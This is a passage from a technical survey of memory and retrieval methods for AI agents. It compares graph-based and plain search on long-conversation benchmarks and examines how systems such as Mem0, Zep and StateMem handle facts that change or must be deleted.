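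Paul and colleagues found that replacing their system's facts, topics and summaries with triples lowered its LoCoMo score from 79.1% to 76.1%. They attribute most of that loss to missing content rather than to the heavily linked speakers. Only 3.4% of the triples that reached the reader had a date, compared with 52.4% of the facts. Nearly all the loss was on questions about time, where the score fell from 74.3% to 61.7%. HippoRAG gives the reader original passages, so it avoids this loss if the passages include their dates.

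### When extraction misses a link

The walk can only follow edges that the language model extracted. If the model extracted from N1 only that Priya joined the Lisbon office, the original HippoRAG would give N1 and N4 a score of zero for Q3 and return only the notes about peanuts and lunch. Missing edges affect HippoRAG 2 less because every passage is also a starting point for the walk, so N1 can still rank high through its similarity to the question.

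*Don't Worry About Quality* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared graphs that several language models built from the same sentences. The models made similar kinds of errors in different proportions. They missed edges that connect two facts, dropped qualifiers such as times and places, made relations too general, attached them to the wrong entity or reversed their meaning. A walk that ignores relations and direction would not be affected if a model reversed a relation and wrote that Tomás manages Priya, but it would fail if the model left out the edge.

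A builder who wants to run extraction on a small local model should test it first. In the 2024 experiments, Llama-3.1-8B nearly matched GPT-3.5 on MuSiQue and HotpotQA but lowered HippoRAG's recall@5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 89.1% to 77.5%. The 70-billion-parameter version did about as well as GPT-3.5 overall. REBEL, an older model built for extracting relations, produced about half as many triples as GPT-3.5 and lowered average recall@5 from 72.9% to 58.4%.

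Ma and colleagues' own system, CS-RAG, is designed to handle gaps in the graph. It splits a question into steps with one relation each, such as "who manages Tomás?" and "where does that person work?" If no candidate stands out for a step, it searches the original passages for that step instead of following the graph.

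## The three methods compared on agents' histories

The previous two sections covered tests of graph methods mostly on Wikipedia passages, novels, textbooks and manuals. Four studies have compared graphs with plain search on conversations, or on long texts that an agent receives piece by piece. They reach different conclusions, often because their setups differ in ways that have little to do with graphs.

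### Three kinds of graph on LongMemEval

For *Does Memory Need Graphs?*, Hu, Wei and colleagues built flat and graph indexes inside one program so they could change one stage at a time. Llama-3.1-8B extracted the memories, and Contriever produced the embeddings. They ran the tests on the short (S) and long (M) versions of LongMemEval.

Their similarity graph links an entry to its nearest neighbours if a model classifies them as related. Their triple graph has entities as nodes, and the search finds an entity by its name. Their description graph adds a model-written description of each entity, and the search compares the question with these descriptions. All three searches then add everything one step away from the first matches. The table shows recall@5 in percent. "Derived text" means a summary, facts and keywords for each session, combined into one vector.

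| Index | S | M |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, raw session as key | 90.2 | 71.1 |
| Flat, derived text as key | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Flat, both as separate keys | 93.8 | 76.9 |
| Similarity graph | 84.2 | 60.4 |
| Triple graph | 91.2 | 66.1 |
| Description graph | 93.3 | 76.6 |

Search worked worse with links between similar entries than with no graph. Similar entries already have similar embeddings, so following the links adds few useful entries that an embedding search would miss. It also brings in entries that resemble a match but not the question.

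The description graph beat the flat index of derived text by 3 points on S and 6 on M, but a flat index that also used the raw session as a key did as well as the graph. Hu, Wei and colleagues left raw text out of the keys in their main comparison, and this omission favors the graph.

Searching entities by description works better than searching by name because descriptions record what happened. For example, one user asked what dish they had mentioned making for a friend a couple of days earlier. Searching by name found entities such as "recipe ideas" and "couple of days". Searching by description found "last weekend", which the model had described as the time when the user made a chocolate cake for a friend's birthday.

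### Why following links adds noise

If a search for Q3 ("Which city does Tomás's manager work in now?") first matches Tomás, one step through the graph adds Priya, peanuts and Satay House, along with every session that mentions any of them. That is harmless with six notes. After a year, Tomás might have a hundred neighbours, and their sessions could make up half the history. The reader still gets only five sessions, so the program has to pick them from a much larger pool.

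The result depends on how it picks them. The next table gives recall@5 on LongMemEval-S, again in percent.

| How the program ranks sessions | First matches only | With neighbours added |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the question to the whole session | 95.5 | 86.2 |
| Similarity of the question to the matched entity | 96.4 | 95.9 |
| The same, with ties broken by the number of matched entities | 96.4 | 96.4 |

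When the program ranks by whole sessions, the added sessions compete equally with those of the first matches. When it ranks by entity, the neighbours usually score lower than the first matches, so they do little harm. Adding the neighbours never raised recall@5. Bao and colleagues had a similar result with RAW-RAG, which lost nearly 6 points when its search followed links between windows.

Ji, Li and Hooi (2026) add in *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* that fixed expansion cannot reach evidence that has no link to the first matches. In their system, after each result, a model reads short labels on the links and chooses which to follow. This resembles the repeated searching described earlier, with a graph in place of a search box.

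### What the reader gets

For the end-to-end test, Hu, Wei and colleagues dropped the expansion step, so the program follows no edges. It matches the question to entity descriptions and returns the sessions those entities came from. The graph's advantage must therefore come from collecting facts by entity, which a flat index of entity descriptions could also do.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers with stronger models (GPT-4o-mini for extraction, text-embedding-3-small for embeddings and GPT-4o as the reader). GPT-4o received either the five best sessions or the text of the twenty best keys.

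| Index | S, five sessions | S, twenty keys | M, five sessions | M, twenty keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, derived text | 76.0 | 75.2 | 63.8 | 62.0 |
| Flat, derived text and raw session | 75.6 | 77.4 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| Described entities | 89.2 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 59.2 |

The graph clearly won when the reader got whole sessions but lost when the reader got only keys. A flat key contains a summary, facts and keywords for an entire session, so twenty of them cover much more of the conversation than twenty entity descriptions do.

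One question is how much a painting of a sunset is worth compared with what the user paid for it. The graph returned an entity containing the fact that a flea market find was worth triple its price, but nothing connected the find to the painting, so the reader (here the small Llama model) did not answer. The flat index returned a note that mentioned both the find and the user's interest in art history, and the reader answered correctly.

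The graph gained a large advantage from whole sessions only with the stronger models. With Llama-3.1-8B for both extraction and reading, the graph scored 62.0% on S, compared with 61.4% for the flat index of derived text and 63.8% for the flat index with raw sessions.

The 13-point accuracy lead on S is also surprisingly large, because recall@5 differed by only 4 points. On M, the gaps in recall and accuracy were both about 11 points. Hu, Wei and colleagues name GPT-4o as the reader in one table and GPT-4o-mini in another, so the 89.2% needs an independent check.

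The graph also did poorly on questions about what the assistant had said, which the main recall figures leave out. Hu, Wei and colleagues built it only from the user's messages, after a model had discarded those it classified as uninformative. Results on these questions were worse with the stronger extraction model, which discarded more messages. An agent's history consists largely of its own actions and tool output, so a builder should index those too.

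### MemoryAgentBench

MemoryAgentBench, which Bao and colleagues used to test RAW-RAG, comes from Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*. A program sends the agent a long text in chunks, with instructions to memorize each one, and asks questions only after the last chunk. The texts average between 103,000 and 1.44 million tokens, depending on the task. The 2,071 questions test four abilities:

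- **Accurate retrieval** uses questions about one or several passages in a large pile of documents, LongMemEval questions, and multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a novel.
- **Test-time learning** gives the agent thousands of labeled sentences and asks it to label new ones. The labels are arbitrary numbers, so GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.6% without the examples. The agent also has to recommend films after reading conversations about them.
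- **Long-range understanding** asks for summaries of novels and answers to questions about detective stories.
- **Selective forgetting** gives the agent numbered facts, some of which contradict earlier ones. The fact with the highest number counts.

The table shows average scores with GPT-4o-mini as the reader and ten retrieved chunks. The last row shows GPT-4o-mini reading the most recent 128,000 tokens.

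| Method | Retrieval | Learning | Understanding | Forgetting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 60.5 | 44.5 | 35.6 | 25.5 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 54.7 | 45.1 | 37.0 | 16.0 | 38.2 |
| GraphRAG | 40.9 | 24.8 | 19.9 | 8.0 | 23.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 65.1 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| No retrieval | 49.2 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 25.0 | 42.2 |

HippoRAG 2 and BM25 tied overall, but HippoRAG 2 was better at retrieval and BM25 at learning from examples. Li and colleagues reported a clear lead for HippoRAG 2 because they used only the retrieval and forgetting questions.

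It isn't clear that HippoRAG 2's lead in retrieval comes from following links. It beat BM25 by as much on questions that need only one passage (76% to 66%) as on questions that need several (66% to 56%). It also used the encoder NV-Embed-v2, which Hu, Wang and McAuley did not test without the graph. When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues did so for their HippoRAG 2 paper, the graph added only about 3 points on MuSiQue.

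HippoRAG 2 also depends on short chunks. When the chunks grew from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its score fell from 76% to 49% on single-passage questions and from 66% to 38% on the other questions. BM25 scored the same at both sizes. Poorer extraction from long chunks may be part of the reason, since the original HippoRAG extracted triples less accurately from longer passages.

Graph methods did worst at learning from labeled sentences. HippoRAG 2 scored 61.4% and GraphRAG 39.8%, compared with 75.4% for BM25 and 82.0% for GPT-4o-mini reading the text directly. Each example is a sentence followed by a number, with few entities and relations for a graph to link.

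GraphRAG did worst at summarizing novels, a task that should suit a system built for broad questions. It scored 0.4 out of 100, and no more than 1.2 when Hu, Wang and McAuley tried two other reader models. Scores this close to zero suggest a problem with the setup, perhaps the use of local instead of global search.

### EvoMemBench on the same questions

Part of EvoMemBench, by Wang and colleagues, reuses MemoryAgentBench's retrieval and forgetting questions. Both benchmarks retrieve ten results, but EvoMemBench uses its own code and a stronger reader model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Each cell gives the MemoryAgentBench score first, then the EvoMemBench score.

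| Question set | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 45.3 / 50.3 | 43.3 / 21.3 | 35.0 / 22.0 |
| One passage | 66.0 / 73.0 | 57.0 / 38.0 | 47.0 / 31.0 |
| Several passages | 56.0 / 55.0 | 47.0 / 38.0 | 47.0 / 31.0 |
| Events in novels | 74.6 / 88.8 | 71.4 / 83.6 | 34.4 / 74.2 |
| Replaced facts, single-hop | 48.0 / 54.0 | 29.0 / 30.0 | 14.0 / 18.0 |
| Replaced facts, multi-hop | 3.0 / 7.0 | 3.0 / 4.0 | 2.0 / 4.0 |

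In EvoMemBench, BM25 led on all six sets, and embedding search and GraphRAG tied at 4% on the last. But BM25's lead over the embedding model on LongMemEval was 29 points in EvoMemBench and 2 in MemoryAgentBench, with the same encoder and questions. The embedding score fell by half, although the stronger reader should have raised it. The likely cause is how the programs split the text, so neither gap reliably measures how much better BM25 is.

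BM25's lead also disappeared when the agent had to carry knowledge from one task to the next. Wang and colleagues tested this on 884 tasks in 120 groups, with the tasks in each group sharing a background text. On the easiest third, embedding search scored 50.0%, GraphRAG 48.0% and BM25 47.2%, all below the 52.1% of an agent without memory. On the hardest third, BM25 scored 10.1%, the other two just under 8%, and the agent without memory 0%.

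Wang and colleagues conclude that memory helps with hard tasks and can hurt with easy ones. However, they ranked the groups of tasks from easy to hard by the score of the agent without memory. That agent is bound to score well on the "easy" groups and badly on the "hard" ones, so part of this pattern would appear even if memory had no effect.

### Memory for doing tasks

EvoMemBench also tests whether memory helps an agent act. In one test, the agent uses tools to manage files, control a vehicle, trade stocks and book travel. Wang and colleagues rewrote the requests so that later ones depend on earlier ones. For example, a user asks for a new directory and then asks the agent to move a file into "the directory you created". The researchers limited how much text the agent could read at once and dropped the oldest part of the history when it no longer fit.

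The next table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed. ReasoningBank stores strategies drawn from earlier work, and AWM stores reusable workflows. The table leaves out the results for the 64,000-token limit because most of the vehicle-control figures at that limit match the paper's partial-credit scores for file management.

| Memory | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
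| None | 28.5 | 35.5 | 39.5 |
| BM25 | 36.5 | 44.5 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 34.5 | 39.5 | 42.0 |
| GraphRAG | 35.0 | 36.5 | 41.0 |
| AWM | 31.5 | 43.0 | 35.0 |
| ReasoningBank | 43.0 | 49.5 | 48.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that this kind of work favors stored procedures, but among the procedural methods only ReasoningBank's results support that. It had the best score at all three token limits. At 16,000 tokens, the five procedural methods averaged 32.6%, below the 35.3% average of BM25, embeddings and GraphRAG, and one procedural method did worse than no memory.

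Procedures are still worth storing. A search will easily find N2 ("The build failed with error E-4471 because the disk was full") when the same code comes up again, but a stored procedure such as "When a build fails, check the disk space first" could also help with a different error code.

Plain search with BM25 or embeddings did well when similar tasks recurred. Agents that kept their memory from one tool task to the next had an average success rate of 61.5% with GraphRAG, 63.5% with BM25, 65.5% with embeddings and 68.5% with ReasoningBank, compared with 45% without memory. In a simulated household, agents completed about 82% of 200 tasks with A-Mem, which writes notes and links them, 77.5% with GraphRAG and 67.5% without memory. GraphRAG did slightly better there than ReasoningBank or AWM.

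### Changing only the search

Sun (2026), in *Entity-Memory Graph Retrieval Improves Evidence Coverage in Long-Conversation Question Answering*, compared a graph with an embedding search that used the same stored text, vectors, reader and prompt. The test used all 1,986 questions from the ten LoCoMo conversations. In the graph, each turn is a node linked to the entities it mentions and to the turns before and after it. The reader gets the original turns.

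The program first matches the names in the question to entities. It divides each match by the logarithm of one plus the entity's number of links, so that heavily linked entities count less. An exact match to an entity with three links scores 0.72, and one with 300 links scores 0.18. If a person's name is the only match in a turn, it counts for a quarter of its score. The turns before and after a match get half of its score. The final ranking combines the two signals:

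score = 0.3 × entity score + 0.7 × cosine similarity

If too few turns match, the program fills the remaining places from the ordinary embedding search. The table shows recall of the marked evidence and the F1 of the answers, both in percent.

| Turns retrieved | Recall, embeddings | Recall, graph | F1, embeddings | F1, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.4 | 64.2 | 39.9 | 39.8 |
| 10 | 68.9 | 74.5 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
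| 25 | 79.7 | 84.5 | 42.1 | 42.6 |
| 50 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 42.1 | 41.8 |

The graph found more of the evidence at every setting, but the answers did not improve measurably. The test may not have been sensitive enough to show a benefit. Going from 5 to 50 turns raised the embedding search's recall by 27 points but its F1 by only 2, so a 5-point gain in recall was unlikely to show up in the answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, wrote the answers.

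F1 scores were also misleading for some answers. Asked how long Mel and her husband had been married, the reader correctly answered "5 years" when it had the right turn, and that answer scored 0.364. Without the turn, it gave a longer, wrong answer that scored 0.429.

Almost all the gain in recall came from matching entities. Removing the entity score lowered recall by 4.8 points, which cancelled the graph's whole advantage at 25 turns, while removing the links between neighbouring turns lowered it by 1.7.

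None of this involves following relations from one entity to another. For Q3, the program would match Tomás in N1, N3 and N5, but it would not follow Priya from N1 to her move in N4. It would reach N4 only because that note falls between N3 and N5 in time. Fusing an ordinary keyword search with the embeddings might have brought the same gain, but Sun did not include BM25 in the comparison.

### Why the results differ

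The embedding model can matter more than the graph. On MemoryAgentBench's retrieval questions, plain embedding search scored 33.9% with Contriever and 54.6% with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. HippoRAG 2, which uses a graph, scored 65.1%, which is 31.2 points above Contriever but 10.5 above the OpenAI model. In Sun's study, a different encoder lowered the graph's recall by about 2 points, roughly half of what the graph had gained.

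**A reranker** can close much of the gap between plain search and a graph. MemoryAgentBench and Sun's study tested plain search without one. RAW-RAG's reranker added about 4 points on MemoryAgentBench, and RAW-RAG scored above HippoRAG 2 even without it. The comparison is approximate because the results come from separate papers, though they used the same reader.

**The unit of text** given to the reader can reverse a result, as it did when Hu, Wei and colleagues used keys instead of sessions, and so can the unit that a paper scores. In the *MemORAI* tests, where every system used Contriever, HippoRAG 2 had a recall@3 of 75.5% for sessions but only 27.8% for single turns, so it often found the right conversation but not the turn that contained the answer.

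**The type of question** affects how much a graph helps or hurts. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) compared a knowledge graph built for each LongMemEval question with a search for the five closest raw chunks, using the same reader. The raw chunks scored 30 points higher on questions about what the assistant had said, 16 higher on what the user had said and 8 higher on updated facts, but only 4 higher on questions that require information from several sessions.

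The amount of unrelated text matters too. *TAGGRAPH* (2026) compares BM25 with several graph searches over the same extracted notes. BM25 beat the best graph search on LongMemEval-S, where most of each history is unrelated to the question, but a graph search that stayed close to its starting points beat BM25 on the main part of ATANT, a benchmark of short, coherent stories. A graph may therefore work best on a single project's notes, where neighbouring entries usually belong together.

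No retrieval method did well on questions like Q3, which require both following a link between facts and using the current version of a fact that has been replaced. On MemoryAgentBench's questions of this kind, HippoRAG 2 scored 5%, BM25 3% and GraphRAG 2%. HippoRAG 2 answered 66% of the ordinary multi-hop questions correctly, so finding the links was probably not its main difficulty.

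## Keeping up with facts that change

Each of the methods described so far can give the reader both N1, which places Priya in Lisbon, and N4, which places her in Oslo. Even when the search succeeds in this way, the answer to Q3 ("Which city does Tomás's manager work in now?") can be wrong. This may help explain why the searches compared in MemoryAgentBench and EvoMemBench scored 7% or less on multi-hop questions about replaced facts.

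Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, call this failure "state drift". The fact is in the text the model reads, but the model acts on an outdated or incomplete version of it. A better search can't fix state drift, but it could fix a retrieval failure, such as a search that returns N1 without N4.

To find out how common drift is, Fan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the 306 LongMemEval questions that span several sessions, with all the evidence in the prompt. The model got 36 wrong. Judge models labeled an error as drift only if no other explanation fitted, such as a badly formatted answer or a mistake in reasoning from the current value. Judges from two model families agreed on drift for 16 of the 36 errors. Of the other 20, ten were questions the model should have declined to answer, nine were answers in the wrong format, and one was a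 reasoning mistake.

The 16 are probably an upper limit, because two people who labeled a small sample of the errors, including many that the judges had disagreed about, both found less drift than the judges did. Drift also covers more than outdated facts. It accounted for only 2 of the 8 errors on knowledge-update questions, but for 10 of the 14 on multi-session ones. In one of these, a user had three fish tanks, including a 20-gallon one they had discussed at length and a one-gallon one they had mentioned only in passing. When asked how many tanks the user had, the model answered two, although the question mentioned the small one. Nothing had replaced the small tank, so the model had overlooked a current fact rather than used an outdated one.

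### What happens when N4 arrives

A memory system can deal with the change in Priya's office when it stores N4, when it searches, or when the reader answers.

The simplest procedure is to keep every note with its date and have the reader resolve any conflicts. On 18 May, the program stores N4 and leaves N1 unchanged. When Q3 arrives, it searches, sorts the results by date and adds today's date to the prompt. The reader finds Tomás's manager in N1, finds two offices for her and uses the more recent one. This loses no information and needs no model calls when notes are stored, but the search has to return both notes and the reader has to compare their dates. Hu, Wei and colleagues suggest filtering out old entries by timestamp when a question is only about the present. For Q3, such a filter would also remove the manager's name, which only N1 contains.

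Mem0 resolves the change at writing time. From N4, a model extracts "Priya works in the Oslo office", and a search finds the similar stored fact "Priya works in the Lisbon office". The model then chooses one of four operations:

- Adding the new fact leaves both offices in the store.
- Updating replaces the Lisbon fact with the Oslo one.
- Deleting removes the Lisbon fact.
- Doing nothing leaves only Lisbon.

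After a correct update, the reader's task is easy because it receives only one office. If the system wrongly leaves the memory unchanged, every later search returns the old office, Lisbon.

Zep, another memory system, puts the dates on the edges of a knowledge graph. According to Fan and colleagues, each edge has a validity period, which Zep ends when it detects a contradiction. *SodaMem* (Wan, Wu and Lyu, 2026) describes a similar procedure for its own system. N1 becomes the fact (Priya, works in, Lisbon office), valid from 3 March with no end date. N4 produces a new fact with the same subject and predicate, so the program marks the Lisbon fact as superseded, sets its end date to 18 May and links the two. For Q3, the search leaves out facts that are no longer valid.

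SodaMem also records when someone mentioned a fact and when the event happened. If N4 had read "Priya moves to the Oslo office on 1 July", Lisbon would still be the right answer to Q3 in June, even though the note about Oslo was newer.

The weak point is detecting the conflict. If the model extracts "joined" from N1 and "moved to" from N4, a rule that looks for matching predicates finds no conflict, and both office facts stay marked as valid. The program can also find a conflict where none exists, because some predicates can have several values at once. If Priya splits her week between two offices, closing the Lisbon fact makes the store wrong.

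Fan and colleagues' StateMem also tracks which other facts a change affects. For each turn of the conversation, a model writes short statements called state units and records which units depend on which. From N1 it could write "Priya is Tomás's manager" and "Priya works in the Lisbon office". If it also recorded in April that Tomás sends his expense forms to Lisbon because his manager works there, that unit would depend on the one about Priya's office.

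When N4 arrives, the model replaces the Lisbon unit with "Priya works in the Oslo office". A simple program then follows the recorded dependencies, without a model call, and flags the unit about expense forms as possibly out of date. At question time, the reader gets all the active units, and each flagged unit comes with the reason for its flag and an instruction to work it out again from current values. For Q3, the reader gets Tomás's manager and one office. It should answer Oslo when asked where Tomás should send his forms.

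A question about the past shows another difference between the four procedures.

| Procedure | What the store holds after 18 May | Answer to "Where did Priya work in April?" |
|---|---|---|
| Dated notes | N1 and N4, unchanged | Lisbon |
| Mem0, after a correct update | Priya works in Oslo | Unknown |
| Validity dates | Lisbon from 3 March to 18 May, Oslo from 18 May | Lisbon |
| StateMem | Oslo as active, Lisbon as superseded | Unknown, because the reader gets only active units |

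### Evidence for and against updating

In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao and colleagues examined all 33,902 decisions that Mem0 made while storing the LoCoMo conversations. Only 4.4% were updates or deletions. Many of those were duplicates or malformed, so 1.9% of all decisions changed any stored text, compared with 1.3% on LongMemEval.

They then turned every update into an addition and ignored every deletion. Accuracy on LoCoMo rose from 67.4% to 69.4%, with gains on all four question types. The gain is about 32 questions out of 1,540 and could partly be chance, but the updates clearly weren't helping. But LoCoMo is a poor test of updates. According to Fan and colleagues, none of its questions requires choosing between an old and a new value, so updates could do harm there but could hardly help.

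Hu, Wei and colleagues used HaluMem, a benchmark of conversations with many changed facts, to compare a store that only adds entries with one that can also update old entries or ignore new ones. Llama-3.1-8B extracted the memories and answered the questions. Adding these two operations raised accuracy from 28.2% to 48.0% when each session's summary, facts and keywords had separate vectors, and from 47.9% to 55.4% when each session had one combined vector.

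This advantage of updating depends on how the index arranges the entries. Hu, Wei and colleagues used the same models but gave each fact and keyword its own vector. Their store, which only added entries, scored 54.9%, practically the same as the best score with updating. Updating may therefore have made up for an index in which single facts were hard to find because one vector represented all of a session's facts.

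The updates were also unreliable, with the two updating stores making only 11% and 15% of the required changes correctly. HaluMem's developers found the same problem in finished products, and Hu, Wei and colleagues reproduce their results. On the medium-length conversations, Mem0 made 25.5% of the required updates correctly and missed 74.0%, while Zep made 47.3% correctly and missed 52.3%. Their answers were about equally accurate, at 53.0% and 55.5%. On the longer conversations, Mem0 made only 1.5% of the updates correctly, compared with 37.4% for Zep, and answered 28.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.2%. Zep's approach therefore seems to hold up better as a history grows, although the developers did not report which extraction and embedding models each system used.

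Dated raw text did better than Zep and Mem0 on LongMemEval's 78 knowledge-update questions. With GPT-4.1-mini as the reader, Bao and colleagues' RAW-RAG answered 92.3% correctly, compared with published scores of 74.4% for Zep and 66.7% for Mem0 in the same setup. Zep and Mem0 may have lost points for reasons other than how they handle changes, such as details missing from the extracted facts.

SodaMem, which uses validity dates, had a median score of 90.6% over three runs on the full LongMemEval-S, and its best run scored 92.8%. The same model answered the questions and graded the answers, which may have raised the score. SodaMem also combines keyword, embedding and graph searches with an agent that can search again, so the result doesn't show how much the validity dates contribute.

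### StateMemBench

Fan and colleagues built StateMemBench to test state drift separately from retrieval. It has 234 invented conversations about shopping, personal finance and research projects. Of these, 190 have 18 sessions and one question each. The other 44 have about 38 sessions and a three-part question each, which makes 322 questions in total if each part is counted separately. A program generates a list of events for each conversation, such as a new rule, a changed value or an exception, and computes the correct answer by replaying them. A language model then writes the conversation around the events.

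Each conversation also contains a trap. In one, a user sets a regular order of ten snack packs a week and works out that a two-week trip needs 20. Later the user cuts the weekly order to seven. Asked for the two-week total, the agent should answer 14, but one that repeats the earlier number will answer 20. In other traps, a frequently mentioned value competes with the right one, or a rule gives a new result because an amount has changed. For 39 questions, the earlier answer is still correct, so an agent that always prefers the latest mention gets them wrong.

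The table shows the percentage of correct answers with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The last column is calculated from Fan and colleagues' published results for each question type.

| Method | All 322 questions | 39 questions whose earlier answer still holds | The other 283 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no retrieval | 14.9 | 64.1 | 8 |
| BM25 | 14.3 | 87.2 | 4 |
| Embedding search | 20.5 | 100.0 | 10 |
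| HippoRAG | 18.4 | 92.3 | 8 |
| GraphRAG | 17.4 | 69.2 | 10 |
| LightRAG | 9.3 | 61.5 | 2 |
| StateMem | 36.3 | 87.2 | 29 |

Embedding search scored highest overall among the plain and graph searches, but 39 of its 66 correct answers were to questions where nothing needed updating. On questions that did require an update, none of these searches got more than about 10% right, while StateMem got 29%.

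With the smaller model Qwen-3.5-9B, StateMem scored 23.3% overall and GraphRAG 22.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. StateMem therefore needed a more capable reader model to benefit much from its organized list of current facts.

Most of StateMem's gain came from two simple features. With DeepSeek, extracting state units without marking any as superseded scored 17.4%. Marking the superseded units raised the score to 29.8%, and adding an instruction to recompute values raised it to 37.3%. The dependency flags, StateMem's most distinctive feature, lowered the score slightly to 36.3%. They led the reader model to treat some answers that were still correct as doubtful, mainly in longer conversations. With Qwen, the flags added about one point.

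Fan and colleagues warn that StateMem's advantage on StateMemBench is an upper limit, because they designed the method to counter the same mistakes that the benchmark's traps exploit. Apart from the 39 questions above, they kept a conversation only if Claude Haiku 4.5, reading all of it, fell for the trap in at least three of five attempts. The full-history baseline scores low partly because of this selection, so its scores don't show how often drift happens in ordinary use.

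On LongMemEval, a benchmark designed by other researchers, StateMem scored 65.6% with DeepSeek, compared with 66.6% for the full history and 59.4% for Mem0. It did much better than the full history on questions about time (62.4% against 39.1%) but much worse on questions about what the assistant had said (60.7% against 100%). On knowledge-update questions, the type closest to Q3, it led by one question out of 78.

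StateMem also makes one model call per turn, or between 165 and 600 per conversation in StateMemBench. It gives the reader every active unit, and these conversations are at most about 15,000 tokens long. For longer histories, Fan and colleagues suggest retrieving only part of the store, which would bring back the risk of missing a needed unit.

### Applying the same rules at answer time

A system can also work out the current state when it answers. Fan and colleagues tested this with a wrapper, a prompt that replaces the reader's usual instructions and can go with any memory system. The reader gets the whole conversation, the passages that the memory system retrieved and the question. It first writes a summary of at most 250 words showing how each relevant value changed, in order and with turn numbers. For Q3, this could be "3 March: Priya becomes Tomás's manager, in Lisbon. 18 May: Priya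 moves to Oslo. Current office: Oslo." It then answers according to four rules:

- A later value replaces an earlier one.
- A standing rule outranks what someone did on one occasion.
- The reader recomputes derived values from current inputs and doesn't reuse old results.
- A fact stays valid unless something replaced it or it expired.

Writing any summary before answering might help, so Fan and colleagues also tested a control prompt. It has the same text and length limit but asks only for a summary of the relevant information. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 60 questions from each benchmark.

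| Memory system | StateMemBench: alone | StateMemBench: control | StateMemBench: wrapper | LongMemEval: alone | LongMemEval: control | LongMemEval: wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 21.7 | 48.3 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 40.0 | 41.7 |
| Mem0 | 28.3 | 56.7 | 71.7 | 45.0 | 58.3 | 60.0 |
| A-Mem | 33.3 | 51.7 | 75.0 | 35.0 | 51.7 | 55.0 |

The difference between "alone" and "wrapper" is misleading, because a memory system alone gives the reader only the passages it retrieved, while the wrapper and the control also include the whole conversation. The fair comparison is between the wrapper and the control. On StateMemBench, the wrapper led by 15 to 32 points across six memory systems and both readers. The wrapper's rules target the benchmark's traps, so this lead is probably also an upper limit. On LongMemEval, the wrapper led by 12 to 25 points with Qwen, but with DeepSeek it ranged from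 5 points behind to 5 points ahead. DeepSeek apparently follows most changes in LongMemEval without being told how.

The wrapper also beat StateMem on the same 60 StateMemBench questions. With Qwen, it scored at least 56.7% with every memory system, compared with 28.3% for StateMem. In this test, keeping a record of the current state in advance brought no benefit when the whole history fit in the prompt. A summary written without knowing the question did worse than no wrapper, which fits the earlier finding that a model can't predict which details will matter when it writes a summary.

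The wrapper uses 155 more input tokens than the control, but the full conversation came to about 87,000 tokens per question on LongMemEval, so this method doesn't suit an agent with a year of history. A builder could put the same four rules in front of 15 dated search results, but Fan and colleagues did not test the rules without the full conversation.

### Readers that have all the evidence

Bao and colleagues tested how well readers handle changes when the search is perfect. They gave each reader the relevant evidence, in date order, from MEME, the benchmark of 100 histories in which facts change. The last column instead shows DeepSeek-V4-Flash with RAW-RAG's ordinary search. Scores are percentages.

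| What the question requires | GPT-4o-mini, all evidence | Qwen3.5-35B, all evidence | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all evidence | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RAW-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling one value | 98 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Combining several values | 47 | 56 | 63 | 21 |
| Tracing a value's changes | 81 | 89 | 92 | 87 |
| Noticing that a fact was deleted | 39 | 46 | 86 | 29 |
| Working out a value that depends on a changed one | 2 | 40 | 82 | 4 |
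| Recognizing that a change made a value unknown | 36 | 94 | 92 | 18 |
| Average | 51 | 70 | 85 | 43 |

A strong reader can therefore work out most changes from the original text, so a builder who has one doesn't need to update the store. Search is a much bigger problem. On values that depend on a changed one, DeepSeek's score fell from 82% to 4% when it had to rely on RAW-RAG's results. The question about Tomás's expense forms is an example. A search for "expense forms" finds the rule that they go to his manager's office but misses N4, which mentions neither the forms nor Tomás. StateMem avoids this by recording the dependency in advance. An agent can also find N4 by searching again once it has read who the manager is.

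GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the three readers, improved from 39% to 92% on deleted facts and from 2% to 34% on dependent values in a second version of the test. That version chose and arranged the evidence differently and gave the reader instructions suited to each type of question. Nobody has measured the effects of these changes separately, but a developer can test clearer instructions with little effort before building a system to update the store.

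It is less clear whether a weak reader benefits from a store that already holds the current values. Bao and colleagues list this as a question for future tests. The StateMemBench results suggest that it benefits little, since StateMem hardly helped Qwen-3.5-9B. However, the wrapper's explicit rules helped Qwen more than they helped DeepSeek.

### Deleting a person's data

Suppose Tomás asks the assistant to forget his allergy. The assistant could save the request as a new note and rely on the model that reads its notes to follow it. In the MEME test, DeepSeek handled 86% of such cases when given all the evidence and 29% with RAW-RAG's search. Even if the model always followed the request, the allergy would still be in the store for anyone with access to it.

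Marking a fact as superseded doesn't delete it either. StateMem keeps superseded units so that people can check them later, and a graph with validity dates keeps expired edges. Mem0 keeps a history of old and new text, which let Bao and colleagues measure how often it changed its entries, so a deletion has to cover that history too. The next table shows what else a program has to remove to delete N3, "Tomás is allergic to peanuts".

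| Store or index | What to remove | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | The note | Backups and cached copies |
| BM25 | The note's entries in the lists for "Tomás", "allergic" and "peanuts" | The same fact in the keys of other notes |
| Embeddings | The note's vector and the text stored with it | Overlapping chunks that contain the same sentence |
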